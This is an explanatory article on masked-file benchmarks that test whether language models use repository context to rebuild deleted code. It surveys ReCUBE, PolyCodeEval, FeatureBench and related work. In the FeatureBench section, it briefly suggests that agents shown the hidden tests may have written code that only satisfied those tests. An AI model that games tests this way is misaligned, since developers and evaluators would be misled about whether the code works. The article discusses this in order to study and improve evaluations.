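# Masked-file reconstruction benchmarks: testing whether language models use repository context when they write code

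## What a masked-file benchmark asks a model to do

A masked-file benchmark tests whether a language model uses the rest of a software project when it writes code, which is a narrower question than whether the model can program. Researchers remove the working code from one file in a real project and ask the model to write the missing code with the rest of the project available. They then put the model's version into the project and run tests on it. *ReCUBE* (Repository-level Context Utilization Bench; Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026), for example, masks one Python file at a time and gives the model the project's other source files, its documentation and descriptions of the outside software the project depends on.

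### Terms from programming

Programmers keep a software project in a repository, which contains all of the project's code and files and each file's revision history, according to GitHub's *Repositories documentation*. ReCUBE and its predecessors draw their projects from GitHub, a site that hosts repositories. A sizeable project has dozens of code files that depend on one another.

Much of the code in a Python file consists of functions. The Python documentation's *Glossary* defines a function as "a series of statements which returns some value to a caller". A caller is any code that uses the function, and it is often in another file. An import is a line that makes code from one file available in another. A function opens with its signature, which gives its name and its parameters, the inputs it accepts. The lines below the signature form the body, which contains the statements the function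 runs. The body may begin with a docstring, a description for human readers that has no effect when the program runs. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a known input and checks the result.

A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while producing an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the large body of text on which the model trained. Developers measure it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a computer, perhaps to open a file or search for a name, and reads the result before picking the next command.

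In a masked-file task, the target file is the file whose code has been removed. The repository context is everything in the project except the code the model must write, and the cross-file context is the part of the repository context in other source files.

### An invented example

The following project is invented and far smaller than any real one. It has three files. The target file, `settings.py`, contains one function, and masking has left only its signature and a placeholder that stops the program with an error:

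```python
# settings.py (masked)
def load_settings(path):
    raise NotImplementedError
```

The function has no docstring. That is common in practice: Hong and colleagues found no documentation at all in more than half of ReCUBE's target files. The second file, `app.py`, is a caller:

```python
# app.py
from settings import load_settings

settings, warnings = load_settings("settings.txt")
for w in warnings:
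    print(w.line_number, w.text)
```

The third file, `errors.py`, defines a class, which is a template for objects of one type:

```python
# errors.py
class SettingsWarning:
    """A line of the settings file that has no equals sign."""
    def __init__(self, line_number, text):
        self.line_number = line_number
        self.text = text
```

A model that uses only `settings.py` has just a function name and a parameter to work from. The obvious guess is a function that opens the file at `path`, reads each setting into a dictionary (Python's structure for pairing names with values) and returns it. This is decent code and would be correct in many projects.

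Here it breaks the program, because the second line of code in `app.py` unpacks the function's return value into two names, `settings` and `warnings`. If the number of items differs from the number of names, Python stops with an error, as the University of Vermont's *Sequence unpacking* explains. Unpacking a dictionary yields its keys, according to the programming course Execute Program, so a dictionary with five settings crashes the program at once. A dictionary with exactly two, say `theme` and `language`, gets past that line, but `settings` then holds the word "theme" and `warnings` holds the word "language". The program crashes later, when the loop tries to read a line number from the letter "l".

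A correct version returns the dictionary followed by a list of warnings. Each warning is a `SettingsWarning` that records the number and text of a line with no equals sign. The number and order of the returned items come from `app.py`, and the form and meaning of a warning come from `errors.py`. None of this appears in `settings.py`. A unit test could run the function on a file with two good lines and a bad third line, then check for a dictionary with two entries and a list with one warning for line 3. A version that returns only the dictionary fails that test, and any working version passes regardless of how its loop is written.

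In this example, the caller provided most of the evidence about what the missing code should do, and researchers have begun to build on that kind of evidence. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) argues for a benchmark that links each target function to the real code that calls it.

### Passing without the other files

A masked-file benchmark removes code whose correct form depends on other files, has a model write a replacement, and tests the result. A pass is evidence that the model used those files only if it had no other good way to pass, and usually it had several.

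A model can sometimes guess the right code from names alone, without using the rest of the repository. If the function above were named `load_settings_and_warnings`, a model could return two things without opening `app.py`. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a real case of such guessing. A developer was writing a test whose name suggested a function called `convert_camel_to_snake`. CodeGen-2B, which saw only the current file, wrote a call to that function. The real function, defined in another file, was named `camel_to_snake`, and the model got it right once the prompt included that file's code. If the function's name had matched the test's, the original guess would have scored as a success.

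General skill can also let a model pass without using the repository. Half of `load_settings` needs only common sense, since any competent programmer would read the lines and fill a dictionary. If a test checked only for stray spaces around a setting's value, a model could pass it by following ordinary good practice. If `settings.py` was on a public website before the model's training, the model may also be able to reproduce it from memory, including its warnings, with nothing else in its context window. Failure is ambiguous too, because a model can read `app.py` correctly and then mishandle a blank line.

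CrossCodeEval gives some idea of how much of a score can come from such routes. Each task asks for a statement that uses a name from elsewhere in the repository, and Ding and colleagues dropped every task that a small model could complete exactly from the current file. Even so, the largest StarCoder model they tested, with 15.5 billion parameters, reproduced 8.82% of the Python statements exactly without seeing any other file. With retrieved snippets from the rest of the repository, it reached 15.72%. The net gain from the other files was about 7 percentage points, less than half of the final score.

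### From single functions to whole files

Early tests of code-writing models gave the model no other files to consult. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each require one self-contained Python function. The model sees a signature and a docstring, and an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem check its function. OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote the problems by hand, since Codex might have memorized existing ones. Later, researchers also wanted to know how models would use context inside a real project.

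Three benchmarks took up that question in 2023, mostly by asking for a missing line. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RepoEval, which contains 1,600 missing lines, 1,600 missing calls to functions defined in the repository, and 373 missing function bodies. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2024; first released in 2023) has the model predict the next line of a file. In its hardest setting, that line is the first to use code from another file, so no earlier use can serve as a hint. CrossCodeEval followed with about 10,000 unfinished statements in four programming languages. For lines and statements, all three compared the model's text with the original by exact match or by edit similarity, which falls as the number of single-character changes between the two texts rises. Models of the time could process only a small part of a project at once, and RepoBench's completion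 prompts were limited to 1,925 tokens in one version and 7,685 in the other. In 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced windows of a million tokens, and ReCUBE's longest standard task takes about 111,000.

Comparing text is easy, but it misjudges code. In Python, `dict()` and `{}` both create an empty dictionary, yet a model that writes one where the original had the other loses the exact match. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite error: programs that did not work often scored higher on a standard measure of text similarity than programs that did. Zhang and colleagues made an early exception to text matching in repository tasks when they scored RepoEval's function bodies with the repositories' own unit tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo passed on 23.32% of the functions when it saw only the unfinished file, and on 42.63% after two rounds of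 retrieving related code. Tests became the normal method in later benchmarks. A comparison in *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) includes DevEval, where the model writes a function inside a repository and the repository's tests check it, and SWE-bench, where the model writes a patch for a reported problem and is scored with tests that failed before the fix. Hong and colleagues add that text matching lost favour as the leading models approached perfect scores on it. *SWE-Nexus* (October 2026) likewise removes function bodies, keeps the signatures and scores the result with tests.

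### The parts of a benchmark

Someone turning `load_settings` into a real benchmark task would first choose a repository and decide exactly what to delete from it, such as the function's body alone or also the import line that points to `errors.py`. They would also have to decide how much code to remove, which could be one function, a whole file, or all the code that deals with warnings.

In a static setting, the model receives the repository context in one prompt and answers once. In an agentic setting, it works over many steps and has to find files such as `app.py` itself. Tests then check the model's code, and a rule converts the results into a score. Benchmark developers also run the tests on the reference implementation, the original code that they removed, because a test that the original fails is no use for judging a replacement.

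On its own, a score reflects both general skill and the use of context. One way to separate them is to give the model the same task without the rest of the repository and compare the two results. Benchmark makers also need to guard against contamination, where the answer was in the model's training data, and leakage, where the model can find the answer during the test, such as in the repository's revision history. How much the score reflects an understanding of the code depends on all of these choices.

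## How a repository is chosen and a file is masked

### Choosing the projects

Hong and colleagues built ReCUBE from 20 GitHub repositories. Each repository had to be created after January 2025, which lowers the chance that a model saw its code in training. It also needed at least 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 1,000 forks (users' own copies of the project), which are both rough measures of popularity. Finally, it needed a permissive licence, which lets other people reuse and republish the code with few restrictions.

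Because a large repository does many different jobs, Hong and colleagues picked out 40 functional subsets by hand, each a group of files that serve one purpose. The nanochat repository supplies one subset, which contains code for training a GPT model. The openai-agents repository supplies nine, including one for recording what an agent does and another for converting speech to text and back. From each subset, the researchers chose up to ten central Python files as targets, which gave 366 tasks, one per target file. The model must rebuild the target file in each task, but that file is intact and available as evidence in the tasks for other targets in the same subset.

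The tasks are less varied than you might expect from their number. Three repositories (openai-agents, strix and Second-Me) account for 19 of the 40 subsets, so the coding habits of three teams have a large effect on the overall score. The subject matter is also narrow. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that most of the projects centre on language models and that popular repositories favour common coding patterns. Their list includes agent frameworks, document-search systems, speech generators and video generators.

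The filter probably explains much of this, because few projects attract 10,000 stars within about a year, and tools for language models had a good chance of doing so in 2025. An earlier cut-off date would have let in more databases and scientific libraries, but models are more likely to have memorized their code. Familiar patterns also weaken the test a little, because a model that has seen many agent frameworks can guess how another works without reading it.

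Hong and colleagues also list the restriction to Python as a limitation. In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made 150 file-level masking tasks across five languages: Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. The best method they tested rebuilt 76.7% of the files correctly, and performance varied widely across languages.

One reason to expect such variation is that the same mask leaves more information behind in some languages. A Python signature need not state what type of value a function returns. A Go signature must, so a Go version of the invented `load_settings` function would begin like this:

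```go
func LoadSettings(path string) (map[string]string, []SettingsWarning)
```

That line already shows that the function returns a dictionary followed by a list of warnings. In the Python version, a model has to learn this from `app.py`.

Hong and colleagues also built ReCUBE-Large, a set of 138 tasks with longer inputs. The context averages about 146,000 tokens per task, compared with 71,000 in the standard set, and the longest is 338,000. The model still has to rebuild one masked Python file, but it must search about twice as much text for the relevant parts.

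### What masking removes

Before masking, `settings.py` from the invented project might have looked like this:

```python
# settings.py (original)
from errors import SettingsWarning

def load_settings(path):
    settings, warnings = {}, []
    with open(path) as file:
        for number, line in enumerate(file, start=1):
            name, equals, value = line.partition("=")
            name = name.strip()
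            if not equals:
                warnings.append(SettingsWarning(number, name))
            elif name in settings:
                raise ValueError(f"{name} is set twice")
            else:
                settings[name] = value.strip()
    return settings, warnings
```

ReCUBE masks a file by deleting every import and replacing each function body with `raise NotImplementedError`. Here that leaves the two-line version of `settings.py` shown earlier. A docstring would also have remained. All other files, including `app.py` and `errors.py`, stay unchanged. A real target file usually has several functions. The mask removes all their bodies at once, and the instructions require the model to write every one.

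The deleted import named both the file to open and the class to use. Without it, a model has to infer both from the remaining code. `app.py` reads a `line_number` and a `text` from each warning, and `errors.py` defines a class with exactly those two attributes. This is easy in a project of three files, but in a typical ReCUBE task the model has to find the relevant definitions among tens of thousands of tokens.

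Python runs files with unused imports, so Hong and colleagues could have left the imports in, and removing them was a choice that made the task harder. Go does not compile a file with unused imports, so *SWE-Nexus* had to adjust them in Go, though it otherwise preserves the code around the function bodies it removes.

### What the remaining text reveals

A well-chosen signature can reveal a lot about what a function does. OpenManus, an agent framework in ReCUBE, has a function with the signature `format_messages(messages, supports_images)`. The second parameter suggests that some models cannot accept images and that the function must prepare messages differently for them, but it doesn't show whether the function should drop an image or replace it with text. Python programmers can also narrow down what a function accepts by adding type hints, such as `content: str` for a parameter that holds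 text.

Callers show what a function must return, as `app.py` did, and some of them are tests. For the `DocumentIngestionPipeline` class in the context-engineering repository, Hong and colleagues list callers that include a command-line program, a database utility and four files from the project's test folder. Test files can be especially informative because a test usually has the expected result next to the call.

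Neighbouring files show a project's conventions. If every other file reader in the project returns an empty result when a file is missing, the masked one probably does too. Code in the same file would often be a better guide. In paired experiments, Yang and colleagues found that models wrote a function correctly more often when they were given the code of related functions from the same file. ReCUBE removes this code by emptying the whole file, so a model has to infer the conventions from the rest of the project.

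In *SpecAgent*, Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025) tested how much such leftovers help a model. They used 980 tasks from an existing benchmark, each of which asks for one missing function body. An agent explored the repository and prepared notes, which a smaller model then used to write the function. In one condition, only the target function was removed from the repository. In the other, a separate agent also removed the function's callers, the imports that mentioned it and other hints, such as a message announcing what the function was about to do. The pass rate of Qwen3-8B was 30.92% with the leftovers and 27.86% without them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 34.29% and 27.96%.

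Ma and colleagues call these leftovers "future context leakage" and regard them as a flaw in existing benchmarks. The criticism is fair for the autocomplete tool they were building, because in ordinary development no code yet calls a function that hasn't been written. ReCUBE has a different purpose, for which callers are legitimate evidence. The criticism still limits what a ReCUBE score can predict, because rebuilding a masked file is more like restoring a lost module, or replacing one that other code already relies on, than like writing a new feature.

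### How much the docstrings tell

Hong and colleagues sorted ReCUBE's functions by the completeness of their docstrings:

| Docstring | Share of functions | What the model must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | Everything beyond the signature |
| One line on the function's purpose | 27.5% | Inputs, return value, errors and special cases |
| Parameters and return value | 7.2% | Errors and special cases |
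| Detailed, with sections such as examples and errors | 10.9% | Mainly which of the project's own code to use |

The quality of the documentation in OpenManus varies widely. The function that sets up a new `BedrockClient` has no docstring and no parameters except the object itself, so a model must learn from other code what a client should contain. The docstring of `Message.system_message` is "Create a system message", which adds nothing to the name. The docstring of `LLM.ask` is much better, because it explains each parameter, gives the type of the result and lists three kinds of error. One of these errors occurs when a request still fails "after retries", but the docstring does not give the number of retries.

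The amount of detail in a docstring changes what a task measures. With a detailed docstring, the task resembles HumanEval, where a model turns a description into code, and the repository matters mainly for the names and classes the code has to use. Without a docstring, the model has to infer the function's purpose from the code that calls it. ReCUBE's overall score combines both kinds of task, although about 82% of the functions have one line of description or none. Separate scores for well-documented and undocumented files would show how much a model depends on the descriptions.

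A builder could also delete all the docstrings to force models to rely on the other files, but this might make some tasks unsolvable, because a docstring is sometimes the only remaining record of what a function should do.

### When no file records the answer

The original `load_settings` stops with the message "theme is set twice" if a settings file gives two values for `theme`, but nothing in `app.py` or `errors.py` covers repeated settings. A model could reasonably keep the last value, keep the first, or add a warning. All three versions would fail a test that expects an error, and nearly every model that guessed there should be an error would still fail a test that checks for that exact message. A human expert with the same files would also have to guess, so these failures don't measure how well a model used the repository.

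A task is determinate if the masked file, the repository context and ordinary programming knowledge are enough to work out every behaviour that the tests check. Exact error messages and default values often make a task indeterminate, because programmers tend to pick them freely and write them down only once.

Audits of related benchmarks have found many tasks that fall short of this standard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviews 138 tasks in which a model had to fix a reported problem. The reviewers chose tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so faulty tasks are overrepresented in the sample. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required code details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions or behaviour that the task description did not mention. For example,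 one task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a new function named `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a correct solution that used a different name failed.

ReCUBE avoids this trap for the functions in a target file, because their names stay in place, but not for names that the deleted imports brought in. One of its published tests checks that an OpenManus agent cleans up its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it runs code, after finishing a job. The test temporarily replaces the object `SANDBOX_CLIENT` in `app/agent/base.py` with a fake and checks that the agent calls the fake's cleanup function. A model could import the module that contains the client, rather than the client itself, and reach the client through it. That code would clean up the sandbox just as well but fail the test, because Python's standard tool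 for such replacements raises an error when the file has no object of that name. A model might still choose the expected import by copying the style of other files.

Hong and colleagues used Claude Code to write ReCUBE's tests and then verified them by hand. The instructions told Claude Code to write tests that pass on the original file, catch subtle mistakes and check exact values. They did not tell it to check whether someone with only the masked project could work those values out. If the tests pass on the original, a correct file exists, but the evidence needed to write it may have been removed with the masked code. The manual check may have caught some of these cases, though that was not its stated purpose.

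One example of a good test in the instructions is doubtful. The test creates a chat memory with a limit of three messages, adds five, and checks that the last three remain. The two lines of code given as its basis are both in the file that the model has to rebuild. A capable model would probably pass anyway, because the parameter is named `max_messages` and chat programs usually keep the most recent messages, but it would be using general knowledge rather than the rest of the repository.

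Indeterminate tests favour a model that has memorised the original code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. On a masked-file benchmark, such a success would look like good use of context.

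### Checking that the answer is recoverable

A useful rule from *Relic* (2026) is that builders may hide the tests but not the requirements. If a public specification calls for a program that reads any valid JSON data file, a JSON file the model has never seen is a fair test. If the specification only calls for an error log, a test that accepts only one unpublished wording is unfair. In a masked-file benchmark, most of the specification is the repository itself, so a builder should be able to show where a reader could learn each tested behaviour. Many of ReCUBE's tests already cite lines of real code. A simple improvement would be to flag every test that cites only the target file.

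Another safeguard is to have someone who has not seen the answer write the tests. In *TestJack* (2026), an agent writes tests from a task's instructions, the repository and the existing tests, with no access to a solution. A separate program then runs the new tests on a valid implementation. For `load_settings`, the agent would get the masked `settings.py` and the other two files. It would have no reason to write a test that requires the words "is set twice". If it assumed that the last value should apply, its test would fail on the original code, and the builder would learn that the project does not specify which behavior is correct. TestJack lets the agent repair a failed test using edited error reports, which could reveal something about the hidden code. When checking determinacy, it would be safer to discard the failed test.

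A builder can also supply facts that the repository lacks. For *SWE-Nexus*, an agent reads the original code and the hidden tests, then describes the behaviour to restore. The description covers the default values, errors, boundary cases and side effects that the tests exercise, but it must not reveal the code or copy the tests' wording. Stating that a repeated setting is an error would make the `load_settings` task much fairer. But the description could replace the repository as the source of information. If it also stated that the function returns a dictionary and a list, a model would no longer need to open `app.py`. A benchmark that tests the use of context would do better to describe only what no other file records.

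In *CoreCodeBench*, Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such descriptions help. They removed important blocks of code from functions and used GPT-4o to describe what was missing. They then had several models attempt each task with and without the description, and called the difference in pass rates the description's "information gain". They kept a task if the gain was above zero or if none of the models could solve it, which left 48.56% of the tasks.

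That filter removes useless and misleading descriptions, but it would work poorly for ReCUBE. When a description makes no difference, the models may have already found what they needed in the surrounding code, and a benchmark about context should keep such tasks. Keeping every task that no model solved is also risky, because some of those tasks may be impossible.

Someone has to look at the failures to tell an impossible task from a hard one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how its staff did this for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 longer programming tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Agents then investigated each flagged task with access to its repository, because the answer to a question the instructions leave open is often in nearby code. After a researcher reviewed the agents' findings, 200 tasks were judged broken. Experienced software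 engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let wrong code pass.

A similar review of ReCUBE could start with the tests that every model fails. For each test, reviewers would look for the line outside the target file that determines the expected result. If neither the rest of the project nor ordinary programming practice determined it, they would drop or loosen the test.

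## Masks of other sizes, from one function to a whole feature

ReCUBE masks whole files, but a benchmark builder can remove less than a file or much more, and the amount removed affects where a model can find evidence about the missing code. Suppose the invented `settings.py` also contained a function, `save_settings`, that writes each setting as a name, an equals sign and a value. If the builder emptied only `load_settings`, the model could learn the format of the saved settings from `save_settings` and the warning class from the import at the top of the file. It would need `app.py` only for the form and order of the returned items. If the builder emptied the whole file, the model would have to look for all of this elsewhere in the project.

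A larger mask could remove everything to do with warnings: the class in `errors.py`, the list that `load_settings` returns, and the loop in `app.py` that prints it. No remaining file would then show that the program ever had warnings, so the benchmark builder would have to describe them in the instructions. The model would also have to divide the new code among three files and make the parts fit together, so the task would test planning and building as well as reading.

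### The same projects at four sizes

Scores from different benchmarks say little about the effect of size, because the projects differ too. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by cutting all 2,590 of PolyCodeEval's tasks from the same 58 repositories, of which 13 are in Python, 12 in Go, and 11 each in Java, JavaScript and C++. The tasks come at four levels:

| What the model must write | What the task provides | Tasks | Average length | Best strict pass rate |
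|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | Its signature and a description, inside an otherwise intact repository | 2,324 | 29 lines | 71.7% |
| One file | The file's skeleton and descriptions of its functions, inside an otherwise intact repository | 150 | 898 lines | 76.7% |
| A whole repository, from a skeleton | A description, the folder layout, the interfaces and the build files | 58 | 2,464 lines | 31.0% |
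| A whole repository, from nothing | A description | 58 | 2,464 lines | 22.4% |

The strict pass rate here is the share of tasks on which the code builds and passes every test. Code builds when the project's tools can turn it into something that runs. In Java, Go and C++, building includes compiling, which checks names and types across files.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote PolyCodeEval's function descriptions after reading the original code. These descriptions are an important difference from ReCUBE, where many functions have none. They give the model being tested a rough account of what each function should do, so it needs the repository mainly to work out how to implement it.

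The table's scores for files and functions come from different methods, so the higher score for files doesn't show that a file is easier to write than a function. The best result on files came from Codex, an agent running GPT-5.4 that could open other files and use tools. Yang and colleagues didn't test agents on single functions. The best method they tested on functions was RepoCoder, a 2023 technique that retrieves related code, drafts an answer, and uses the draft to retrieve again.

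Even with a single prompt and no retrieval, GPT-5.4 did better on files (55.3%) than on functions (48.8%), probably because the file prompts were larger. For a function, the model saw the signature, the description and some interface details. For a file, it saw the skeleton of the whole file and a description of every function it had to write. The mix of languages also differed between the function and file tasks.

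On functions, RepoCoder raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.8% to 71.7%, using about ten times as many tokens. Nearly all of that gain came from languages other than Python. The score rose from 33.3% to 65.4% in Java and from 52.4% to 78.5% in C++, but in Python it went from 42.5% to 42.1%. The other two models did gain in Python, by roughly 4 and 10 points. Still, a result about context in one language may not hold in another, and ReCUBE contains only Python.

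Whole repositories were much harder. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the best score both from nothing and from a skeleton, and the skeleton raised its score from 22.4% to 31.0%. The skeleton also lowered the share of its repositories that built, from 74.1% to 62.1%. In Java, nine of its eleven repositories built from nothing, but only three built from the skeleton. With a skeleton, an agent's code must fit an existing layout and interfaces as well as its own files, and a single mismatch can stop the build. Repositories that did build passed more than 90% of their tests on average, so many of those that still failed did so on a small share of their tests.

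### Why building matters so much at the file level

The file-level tasks allow a direct comparison between a model that answers from one prompt and the same model working as an agent. Yang and colleagues gave both the same description and skeleton:

| Model | Method | Files that built | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | One prompt | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 88.0% | 76.7% |
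| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One prompt | 73.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 74.0% | 56.7% |

When GPT-5.4 reconstructed whole files from one prompt, 106 of 150 built and 83 passed every test. With Codex, 132 built and 115 passed. At the single-prompt pass rate of 78%, the 26 extra files that built would account for about 20 of the 32 extra passes. So roughly two-thirds of the gain came from getting more files to build, and the rest came from a higher pass rate among the files that built.

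This fits what a compiler checks. A Java or C++ file that calls a method by the wrong name, or passes it the wrong type of value, will not build however good its logic is, and the right name and type are often in another file. Codex raised the build rate by 31.0 percentage points in Java and 27.6 in C++. Python doesn't check names and types until the line runs, so the same mistakes show up later as failed tests. With one prompt, all 13 Python files built, but only five passed their tests. With Codex, 12 built and eight passed.

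A successful build is therefore some evidence that the model used the repository. But an agent with tools can also get a method's name right by guessing, seeing the error and trying again, and the comparison does not separate this from reading the file that defines the method.

Claude Code failed to improve partly because 20 of its 150 runs produced nothing that could be tested, in some cases because they ran past the ten-minute limit. It passed 65% of the remaining 130, though the lost tasks may have been harder than average. In a sample of its failures, Yang and colleagues found that some files still had unwritten functions. In others, the agent had called methods that did not exist or misread what a function returned, even though it could have opened the files and checked.

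### What the rest of the same file adds

Yang and colleagues used 1,891 functions that appear in both the function-level and file-level tasks for their paired experiments on same-file code. In one condition, the model wrote only the function, from its signature and description. In the other, it wrote the whole file, and the researchers extracted that function and tested it alone in the original repository. GPT-5.4's strict pass rate rose from 50.1% in the first condition to 55.0% in the second, and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40.2% to 51.6%.

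Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to "related implementation context". That context comes from the same file, so the result is not evidence about cross-file context. The mask had also emptied the file's other substantial functions, so the model had just written much of the related code itself. It also had the file's skeleton and a description of each neighbouring function, either of which could help. For example, if the description of `save_settings` mentions equals signs, a model can infer how `load_settings` should split a line.

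The gain is a reason to be careful with benchmarks that mask one function at a time. They leave the original neighbouring functions in place, which should help a model at least as much as its own drafts do, so it can score well without using anything outside the file it is editing.

### Removing one more function at a time

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoExperiment, a benchmark that varies the amount of missing code by masking between one and five functions per task. The masked functions are drawn from a set of 85, averaging 26 lines each, in the published code of four machine-learning papers. The papers' experiments cannot run without them. An agent receives the remaining code, the text of the paper with the numerical results deleted, and the commands that run the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and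 report the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of tasks and GPT-4o passed 35.3%. With two missing, they passed 9.6% and 8.5%. With five missing, most of the models scored close to zero. These models are old and their scores are out of date, but the pattern of decline is still worth understanding.

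Much of the drop comes from having to get more functions right in the same task, though Kim and colleagues read it as a sign that the task becomes much harder as it approaches writing everything from scratch. If a model gets one function right with probability *p*, and its successes are independent, it gets *n* functions right with probability *p*ⁿ. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *p* is 0.365, so *p*² is 13.3%, which predicts about 12 passes on the 94 two-function tasks. The model had nine. The difference could be chance, or it could be real, since removing the second function may have removed good evidence about the first, and the agent had the same limits of 50 steps, 30 minutes and one dollar however many functions it had to write.

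Another of their experiments gives better evidence that what a model relies on depends on how much code is missing. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4o with and without the text of the paper. With one function missing, the agent passed almost as many tasks without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%). Looking at individual cases, the researchers found that other functions in the code often showed what the missing one should do, and that agents tended to copy the style of the nearby code. With more functions missing, scores fell faster without the paper, reaching zero with four missing, which suggests that the surrounding code could replace the written description only while most of that code was still there.

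How an agent finds that code matters as well. Kim and colleagues compared several ways of supplying it:

| How the agent got the surrounding code | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 13.9% |
| Search by syntax tree, a map of the code's grammatical structure | 33.3% |
| Search led by the agent, or all the code in the context window | 36.1% |
| Search by embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar pieces of code | 41.7% |

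The third row is ambiguous because the paper's text describes that condition in the first way and its table caption describes it in the second. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 tasks. If so, the best and worst of the three search methods are only three tasks apart. The difference between some code and none is at least seven tasks, so that finding is safer.

### Removing a whole feature

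The code for a feature, such as support for a new file format, is usually spread across many files. To remove the feature, a benchmark builder has to find and remove all of its code without breaking other code that uses the same helper functions. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated this for 24 Python repositories, including pandas and scikit-learn.

Their program starts from a test file for the feature and runs it along with tests of other features, recording which functions call which. A language model then picks out the objects that the file is testing, as opposed to general tools it imports. The program follows the recorded calls from those objects, keeping every function that the other tests also ran and deleting the rest. Finally, it checks that the feature's tests now fail, that the other tests still pass, and that everything passes again once the code is restored.

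Unlike ReCUBE, FeatureBench deletes whole definitions, including their signatures. The instructions therefore have to describe the feature and give the exact names, parameters and import paths that the tests will use. They average 4,818 words. The average solution has 790 lines and 29 functions across 16 files.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, completed 12.5% of the 200 tasks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11.0%, although the same model had solved 74.4% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Both agents passed more than 40% of the feature's tests on an average task. Small error rates also compound across the functions in a task. A model that gets each function right 95% of the time would complete only 23% of tasks with 29 functions, if its errors were independent.

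Some of the failures look like failures to use context. Zhou and colleagues found that Opus 4.5's most common error was Python's `NameError`, which occurs when code uses a name that hasn't been defined or imported. They blame edits that did not carry the necessary references from one file to another. In many other errors, the model had guessed the attributes or parameters of an object defined in another file instead of opening that file.

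Zhou and colleagues then withheld the interface description (the signatures and import paths) on a random subset of 30 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 10.0% to 3.3% (three tasks to one) and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20.0% to 16.7% (six to five). They conclude that clear interfaces are critical. A drop is expected because the tests call functions by name, but differences of one or two tasks are weak evidence. Surprisingly, GPT-5.1-Codex still solved five tasks. It may have found the names in code that still referred to the feature, or it may have memorized them in training, since these are well-known projects.

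Showing the agents the tests had a far larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro went from solving three tasks to 18, and GPT-5.1-Codex from six to 19. The tests gave the agents precise examples of the expected behaviour and a way to check their work. They may also have let the agents write code that satisfied the tests and did little else. Either way, the amount of code cannot have been the main obstacle on those tasks, because the agents could write several hundred lines across many files once they knew exactly what would count as correct.

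A security benchmark also shows that a large mask need not mean a low score. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) masks code in each of 150 scenarios at three sizes, averaging 155, 1,782 and 4,120 lines. Every task comes with a detailed specification of what the code must do. Leaving security aside, the six agents passed the functional tests on between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Larger masks lowered the pass rate, but even if all the best agent's failures had been at the largest size, it would still have passed 74% of those tasks. These results are only loosely comparable with FeatureBench's, because Wu and colleagues used newer models and about 11 functional tests per task, while FeatureBench has about 63 for the missing feature alone.

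Some large tasks are still hard for newer models. *LoLBench* (2026) draws its tasks from long development proposals for large software systems. The best agents, which ran Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks.

A benchmark builder can also use a project's history to decide how much code to remove. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for a project. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) undoes accepted pull requests in a recent version of the code, so the missing part is a real piece of work, such as one bug fix or one new feature. Undoing a pull request is often difficult because later changes have moved or rewritten the code. Of the 900 finished tasks, only 95 came from reversing the change directly. Another 190 required a program to find where the code had gone, and an agent had to reconstruct the other 615. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of the tasks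 both in their original form and in the rebuilt one, so moving the tasks to newer code did not change their overall difficulty.

### Deleting a paper's contribution

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose what to delete by its importance. They took code that researchers had released with their papers and removed the part that implemented each paper's main idea. All but one of the benchmark's 48 tasks began this way. The tasks come from 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics.

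One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. Most of a video model's running time goes to attention, the step that computes how parts of the video relate to each other. SVG-EAR computes some of this exactly and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the class that does this and three of its routines, but kept the declarations of the deleted functions and the code that calls them. The deletion is much like masking a file, but the agent has five hours and can submit versions as it goes, receiving a score on a set of practice cases each time.

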